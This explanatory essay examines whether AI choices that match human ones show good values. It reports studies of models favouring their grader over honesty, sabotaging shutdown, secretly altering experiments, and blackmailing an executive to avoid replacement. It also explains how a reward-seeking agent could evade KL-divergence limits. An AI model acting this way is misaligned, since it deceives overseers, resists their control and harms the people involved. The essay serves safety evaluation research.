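A match is evidence that an AI has good values only if a match is more likely under good values than under the alternatives. Suppose an AI either has good values or only seeks approval, and we start out 80% confident that it has good values, which is odds of 4 to 1. The probability of a match is 0.9 if it has good values and 0.6 if it only seeks approval. After a match, the odds rise to 4 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 6 to 1, and our confidence rises to about 86%. If the probability were 0.9 in both cases, a match would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

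We would have learned more from a mismatch. Its probability is 0.1 if the AI has good values and 0.4 if it seeks approval, so the odds of good values would fall to 4 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 1 to 1, and our confidence in them to 50%. This supports the claim that comparisons with people are useful for exposing problems, even when they do little to show that there are none.

Five independent matches of this kind would raise our confidence from 80% to about 97%, but tests of the same AI are seldom independent. Suppose 60% of approval-seeking AIs have graders that reward human-like choices, and these AIs match people on every test, while the other 40% match on none. After one match, we know that the AI, if it is an approval-seeker, is one of the 60% and would match on the next test too. Further matches would therefore add no evidence that its values are good.

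More varied tests make chance and memorised answers less likely explanations for a match. They do less to rule out approval-seeking, which can produce the expected answer on any subject. Varied training may even encourage approval-seeking. *Physics of RL* studies this with a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In the model, more diverse training makes an AI more likely to learn to reason about reward, because working out what earns a high score helps in every task, while a habit suited to one task may be useless in the next. This is a hypothesis from a simplified model, but it means that good performance across many tasks isn't a clear sign of good values.

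The calculation also leaves out explanations that nobody has thought of. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives about as seriously, and that these motives pose different risks. Someone who considers only two explanations will be too confident in whichever one comes out as more likely.

### A near-perfect match on average

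Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report about as close a match as a study could find. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible responses that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as power or benevolence. In one request, a separated parent learns that their ex plans to take their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's house. The parent could, for example, insist on being consulted or propose a meeting to revisit what the two parents had agreed.

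Ten models, all now old, and 47 Americans chose among such responses, four at a time. The researchers counted how often the models and the people chose each value's response. Across the ten values, the correlation between the average human result and the average AI result was 0.99.

That figure compares averages, and most people differ from the average. Correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some participants had nearly opposite priorities. The correlation was at least 0.99 for every pair of models.

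The options themselves may also explain part of the match. If the responses written to express power usually sounded overbearing, both people and models would avoid them, whatever they thought of power. Their choices would then show that they agree about what makes good advice, but not that they care about the same things. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen the Reddit posts in training.

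The participants and models also filled in a standard questionnaire, rating how much they resembled people with various values. The average ratings of people and models were again close, with a correlation of 0.91. But the values they declared in the questionnaire were only weakly related to those they favoured in the scenarios, with a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Because only ten values were compared, both correlations are very uncertain, and the difference between them means little.

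The link was nearly as weak in people, so its weakness doesn't show that the models lack values. But it does mean that a match on one measure doesn't establish a match on the other. Huang and colleagues call the scenario choices "enacted" values, though choosing a response from a list doesn't commit anyone to acting on it.

In a further experiment, the researchers named a value and told four of the models to pick the response that expressed it. The models succeeded 88.7% of the time on average. Recognising what a value calls for is therefore a separate ability from holding that value, and an AI could use this ability for almost any purpose. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also warn that tests of whether a model matches human moral judgements may not adequately assess the moral reasoning it needs in real use.

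### Changing what the model believes

To tell rival explanations apart, researchers need situations in which those explanations predict different choices. One approach is to give the AI a chance to act on what it has said. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe. If an AI praises equal shares but then favours whichever team reviews its work when dividing a budget, that choice provides evidence that a questionnaire could not.

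Another approach is to change what the AI believes and see whether its choices change accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test whether models were serving the people they worked for or their grader. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what developers want.

The researchers could have stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, but a model might not believe the statement, or might realize it was being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model with this kind of evaluation awareness would appear to be serving users when it was seeking the graders' approval.

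Instead, they changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treated it as established fact. For example, one set described a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop in code, and another described users who prefer the alternative. The documents never described how AI models respond to these preferences, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

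Teaching a model only about the grader was not enough, because the model may conclude that users want the same style and adopt it to please them. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required a certain style of code. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law.

The final method therefore gives the grader and the users opposing preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants A and the users want B, and another copy learns the reverse. The researchers then subtract the second copy's rate of choosing A from the first copy's. A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader.

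The method was tested on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

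| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what it thought would earn a reward. Someone who saw only the results with a grader that rewards honesty would miss this and think the later version more trustworthy, since it broke its promise less than half as often. A comparison with honest people would favour it too.

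Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, for a test where a model faced negative consequences unless it falsified official reports. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 also tended to side more with the grader on matters of pure style. Their tendency to favor one of the other parties over another changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

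These results don't show that the public version of o3 behaved this way, or that current models do. Nearly all the tests involved coding, where training had given models the most practice at satisfying a grader, and a model might follow its grader there but not elsewhere. Both sets of documents also had a side effect in the early version: broken promises became much less common than before, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies reduces this problem but may not remove it.

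The method also fails to rule out some explanations. A model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained would both follow the grader. They might behave very differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

Researchers could use the same method on the dictator game. One copy of the AI would learn that graders reward keeping the money while users want it shared, and another would learn the reverse. If both copies still gave half, approval-seeking would be a much less likely explanation. The AI might still be copying familiar text, so the researchers would also need to test an unfamiliar version of the choice, such as dividing computing time.

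### Standards for claims about motives

Most warnings about reading motives into AI behaviour concern bad motives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Anecdotes excited the ape researchers, such as one about a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right ones.

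Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. It relies on striking examples, lacks control conditions, has unclear theories, and uses words such as "pretending" that assume what it should test. The claim that an AI shares human values is also a claim about motives, so it needs the same checks. For example, a researcher who sees an AI divide money equally could ask it to divide 100 marbles between two empty boxes. If it puts 50 in each, its even splits may reflect a preference for equal halves more than a concern for fairness.

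They also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt people. An actor can also play a saint without being one. When Mei and colleagues told GPT-4 to play the ultimatum game as a mathematician, it was usually willing to accept as little as $1, but when they told it to play as a legislator, it usually demanded $50. There is no good reason to treat either answer as GPT-4's own attitude to unfair offers.

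The analogy has limits, because an actor stops playing the role when the play ends. If an AI plays a helpful assistant in every conversation, its users always deal with the assistant's habits. The question is then how reliably the AI stays in the role, which researchers can test without deciding whether anyone is behind the role.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of evidence, which support different claims about a model. *Behavioural* evidence shows what a model does under stated conditions. *Functional* evidence shows what effects that behaviour has, such as whether it misleads people. *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and to get it researchers must change the suspected cause and test other explanations. Claims about intentions need causal-mechanistic evidence. A behavioural alignment score is behavioural evidence, whereas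 the experiments by Højmark and colleagues are causal evidence for a narrow claim about grader beliefs.

Behaviour that seems to reveal a motive can turn out to have other causes. For example, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. A follow-up investigation found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

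Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tested two *probes*, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes often flagged harmless text, such as sarcasm or a translation of someone else's lie. They had apparently learned to recognise deception as a topic as well as, or instead of, the intention to deceive.

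Critics reply that demanding this much evidence could be dangerous. If an AI blackmails someone, the victim suffers whether the AI was pursuing a goal or playing a part. Gupta and colleagues accept much of this. They note that calls for more evidence have delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels, and they think that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reports. But they object to describing uncertain evidence as settled.

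The reply is convincing for harmful behaviour, but less so for good behaviour. A developer can respond to blackmail without knowing its cause, because the act itself is bad enough. A fair division of a bonus is also welcome whatever its cause. But it is a reason to put the AI in charge of the payroll only if the AI would keep dividing money fairly when nobody was grading it, and that depends on why it divided the bonus fairly.

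## Relying on a match when rare harms matter

An AI in charge of a payroll could divide money fairly almost every time and still steal once in 10,000 payments. No ordinary behavioural alignment score would reveal this, because thefts that rare add at most 0.0001 to the total variation distance between the AI's choices and people's. Two groups of 50 people typically differ by 0.08 on a question with two options.

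### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an AI makes no harmful choice in *n* runs. If its true rate of harmful choices is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one harmful choice.

| Runs with no harmful choice | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful choices in a million uses at that rate |
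|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Mei and colleagues had each chatbot play each role 30 times, which is enough to estimate an average gift but not to rule out an act that occurs on one run in 20. To show that an AI commits a rare harm no more often than people do, a researcher also needs enough human choices to estimate how often people commit it.

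In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues show how much testing a model only once per request can miss. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to trick people into revealing their bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

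Some of that increase could come from mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. It probably wasn't that unreliable, because when it judged another model's answers, those of Olmo 3 7B, it flagged at least one for only 17.9% of the requests.

Running a model thousands of times on every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for this. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But they found that innocuous rewording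 of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare harms in a large deployment from a small test. The researchers measure how likely each test question is to produce the harmful behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers did.

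### Distance measures as safety limits

A developer might try to prevent rare harms by requiring an AI to stay within a fixed distance of human choices. Whether this works depends on how the distance is measured. Suppose an agent copies people 99% of the time and does something harmful that people never do the other 1% of the time. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often the agent and people make each choice, is only 0.01, but the agent would do the harmful thing about 10,000 times in a million uses.

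*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is stricter. The divergence from the agent to people is the sum over all options of *a* × ln(*a*/*h*), where *a* is the agent's probability of choosing the option and *h* is the human probability. It measures how much evidence each of the agent's choices gives, on average, that the agent made it rather than a person. If the agent sometimes does what people never do, *h* is zero for that option and the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules that option out.

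| Measure | If people never do the harmful act | If people do it once in a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from people to the agent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the agent to people | Infinite | 0.08 |
| How many times as likely the agent is to do it | Infinite | About 10,000 |

The direction matters because training a model to predict human choices, as Centaur's developers did, reduces the divergence from people to the model. That divergence barely rises when the model adds a rare harmful act that people don't do. Even in the safer direction, from the model to people, the limit is much weaker if people do the harmful act very rarely. The divergence is then only 0.08, even though the agent does it 10,000 times as often as people.

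A limit on total variation is especially unsuitable for an agent trying to earn a high score. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that the best-scoring agent under such a limit is more likely than people to take an action only if that action has the highest expected score. If that action is fraud, the agent will make fraud as likely as the limit allows.

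### The case for staying close to people

An agent that maximises a score can do great damage if the score leaves something out. For example, an agent whose only aim is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. People trading shares rarely do anything that extreme, so an agent that takes only actions people might take, and about as often as they do, should rarely do so either.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind, the *quantilizer*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of those at random. Each action it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, except that one at the cut-off may gain less.

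With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses from the best 1% of human-like actions, and no action is more than 100 times as likely as it is for people. If people do a certain harmful thing once in 100,000 choices, the quantilizer does it at most once in 1,000. The expected harm from its choices is also at most 100 times the expected harm from human choices. These limits hold even if nobody lists the possible harms in advance.

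*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee about harm also requires that the score not leave out large benefits. Suppose 1% of human actions do $1 million of damage that the score misses, and another 1% do $1 million of good that it also misses. People then do no net damage on average. But if the damaging actions score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose only damaging actions.

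Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple computer games with flawed scores. In video pinball, for instance, an agent can collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, so Carey's true score penalised this trick. Quantilizers had better true scores than agents that maximised the flawed score in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee.

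Repeated decisions weaken the limit further. An agent that causes harm once in 1,000 choices has a 63% chance of causing it at least once in 1,000 choices, compared with 1% for a person whose rate is one in 100,000. If a harm takes three steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01, the sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Applying the method once to a whole plan keeps the factor at 100, but the agent then gets only one choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions, but assumes that the harms from different decisions are independent.

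*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers getting the human-like distribution by training a language model on human text and asking it what a good person would do. The model might instead answer as someone who only believes they are good. Making *q* smaller gives a more capable agent but also selects rarer outputs, which could include the plans of an imagined deceptive AI. A reply to the post points out that quantilizers don't need to be safer than the distribution they start from, only safer than an agent that ignores it. That is a fair defence if the distribution itself is safe.

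### When the limit refers to an imitation of people

Cohen and colleagues examine what happens when a developer limits an agent's KL divergence from a learned imitation of people rather than from people themselves. This matters in practice because developers commonly penalise divergence from the base model during post-training, and the base model is a learned imitation of human writing.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns some weight to every theory of human behaviour a computer program could express. Theories with shorter programs start with more weight, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes people. When something happens for the first time, an agent can switch to a plan that earns almost the maximum reward while staying close to this imitator, even if the people the imitator learned from would never follow that plan.

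The intuition is easier to see with a trainee who has watched a shopkeeper for a year without ever hearing the fire alarm. One theory is that the shopkeeper is honest. Another is that the shopkeeper is honest until the first fire alarm and then empties the till. Both fit everything the trainee has seen. The proof builds on this:

1. For every theory of how people behave, there is a twin theory that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, and afterwards predicts whatever earns a high reward.
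2. The twin's program is only slightly longer, because it takes little code to describe a simple event and a search for reward. If it is 20 bits longer, the twin starts with 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.
3. Both theories have predicted the past equally well, so watching people for longer without the event doesn't change this ratio.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about one in a million. The agent can adopt the plan for a total KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 in the units used above, however long it then follows the plan.

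The divergence from the actual people would be infinite, since they would never follow the plan. A stricter limit only reduces how often the agent can switch. With a limit of 1.4, it could still switch 10% of the time. More human data helps by making simple new events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It uses an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and it requires an agent clever enough to find the high-reward plan. The plan is dangerous only if the reward is flawed, so that earning nearly all of it means doing something bad, such as seizing control of the reward. The theorem shows only that the limit permits such a plan, which training might never find.

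Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a small test with Mixtral, a 2023 language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, whose replies Mixtral wrote. The agent earned more reward the more positive those replies were, but its total KL divergence from Mixtral had to stay within a fixed limit. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say almost nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence.

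With a limit of 10, the agent did the same with less success. A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them, as the theory predicts. But silence is merely rude, and the test doesn't show that today's training leads to catastrophic plans.

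One proposed imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible theories of human behavior gives it, and asks a person for help when the theories disagree. If one of those theories is correct and people would never take some action, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero. Any finite limit on the agent's KL divergence from the imitator then rules the action out. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The agent might also have to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations, where help may be slow to arrive.

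### Whether human conduct is a safe enough standard

An AI that imitates people perfectly is only as safe as those people. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) bases a safety guarantee on trust that human mentors would never complete a catastrophic sequence of actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes a system that answers questions about the world without learning to imitate people, partly because imitation could give it human-like goals.

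People also act under constraints that an AI may not share. A clerk who makes 5,000 decisions a year and does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 decisions would commit one harmful act every 20 years on average. An AI with the same rate that makes a million decisions a day would commit about ten a day. Total harm would rise if the AI made decisions that nobody had time for before, though not if it only replaced clerks who were already making those million decisions. The AI can also act again before anyone has checked its previous decision. And a clerk who cheats risks prison, which may be part of why the human rate is low.

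Copies of one AI can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 independent clerks each have a 1% chance of cheating on any given day. About ten cheat on a typical day, and the chance that they all do is negligible. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an AI cheat only when they read a certain kind of message, which reaches all of them on 1% of days. The average is still ten per day, but all 1,000 cheat on those days and none cheat on the rest. Both groups have the same choice distribution over a year, so comparing the distributions would not reveal this difference.

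If each copy of an AI instead cheats at random on 1% of its runs, the copies are much like independent clerks. The danger is a trigger shared by the copies, which someone could also discover and use deliberately. Researchers can look for one by giving many copies the same inputs and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

Shared triggers also weaken the usual remedy of asking someone else to check. If two independent clerks each wrongly approve 1% of payments, both will wrongly approve about one payment in 10,000. Two copies of an AI that make errors on the same 1% of payments will both wrongly approve one in 100. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents built on different base models may still share weaknesses, because their developers often use similar data and training methods. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) warns that someone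 whom one lender's model wrongly turns down gains little by trying another lender whose model makes the same errors.

Better models may not help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that when language-model agents in financial markets received misleading information, their errors were five to seven times as large as random noise alone would produce, because the agents failed at the same time. A model could do well on every individual test and still add to this risk. The paper recommends testing populations of agents for correlated errors, just as financial regulators monitor risks across banks as well as within each one.

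But there is a case for relying on one system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. It finds that several algorithms provide better information than one, but only if the single algorithm is no better than the others. One much safer system could therefore be preferable to several worse ones. A developer who finds a fault in it can also correct every copy at once, though this helps only if someone finds the fault before the copies have done irreversible harm.

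### The blackmail scenario

In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents chose to blackmail a fictional executive. Each of 16 models played an agent that managed a company's email and had the goal of serving American interests. The agent read emails showing that the company was changing direction and would replace the agent that day with a model that had different goals. Other emails showed that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15.

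These figures don't estimate how often an AI would blackmail someone at work. Anthropic had revised the prompts to make harmful choices more likely in two Claude models. It also removed alternatives, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the board couldn't be reached. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him. When they kept only the threat, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did.

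The high rates no longer apply to some developers' models. In 2026 tests of the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed the executive in 0–1% of runs, though DeepSeek V3.2 still did in 94%. Each test had 100 runs, so a result of zero is still consistent with a rate of up to 3% in that version of the scenario. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's own version of the test.

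A zero misconduct rate on a well-known test may show only that the developer trained the AI to pass that test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios very similar to those in three misconduct tests. This lowered its average misconduct rate on the tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons lowered it to 3%. But training on near-copies of the tests did little to reduce other kinds of misconduct. Examples of an AI advising users on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct on the tests by as much and also improved behaviour elsewhere.

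They attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In a situation this training hadn't covered, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This is another reason to distinguish imitating human text from imitating human conduct, since people write about many things they would never do.

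Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that newer models behaved badly in other invented scenarios, for example by secretly altering an experiment they objected to or helping a company founder hide a suspicious payment. The researchers searched for situations that produce failures, so their results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider too few to rank the models. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a failure rate of 14%.

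Anthropic compared the models with one another and across versions of the scenario. A human comparison group would help separate the scenario's effect from the models' character. Suppose researchers gave people the same emails, the same goal and the same few minutes to act. If 2% chose blackmail, the 96% for Claude Opus 4 would differ sharply from human behaviour. If 60% did, the scenario would explain much of the result, perhaps because it made blackmail look like the only option or read like a thriller in which blackmail was expected. Asking participants what options they saw and whether they took the story seriously would help distinguish these two explanations.

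It would be hard to present human participants with a threat equivalent to the one the AI faced. Losing a job is much milder than being shut down for good, if shutdown matters to an AI at all, while a threat to a participant's life could make blackmail look like self-defence. Researchers could run several versions, including one with only a conflict over goals. But people might act differently at work from how they say they would in a hypothetical scenario.

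Blackmail would be unacceptable however many people chose it. If most people did, that would show how strong the temptation was and might be a reason to judge a frightened employee less harshly, but Johnson would still be a victim. A company that gives an agent access to everyone's email needs one that won't use their secrets against them. It would not hire someone with a 60% chance of blackmailing a colleague when cornered, and it has even less reason to install an AI like that, because copies of the same model may be reading email at thousands of other companies.
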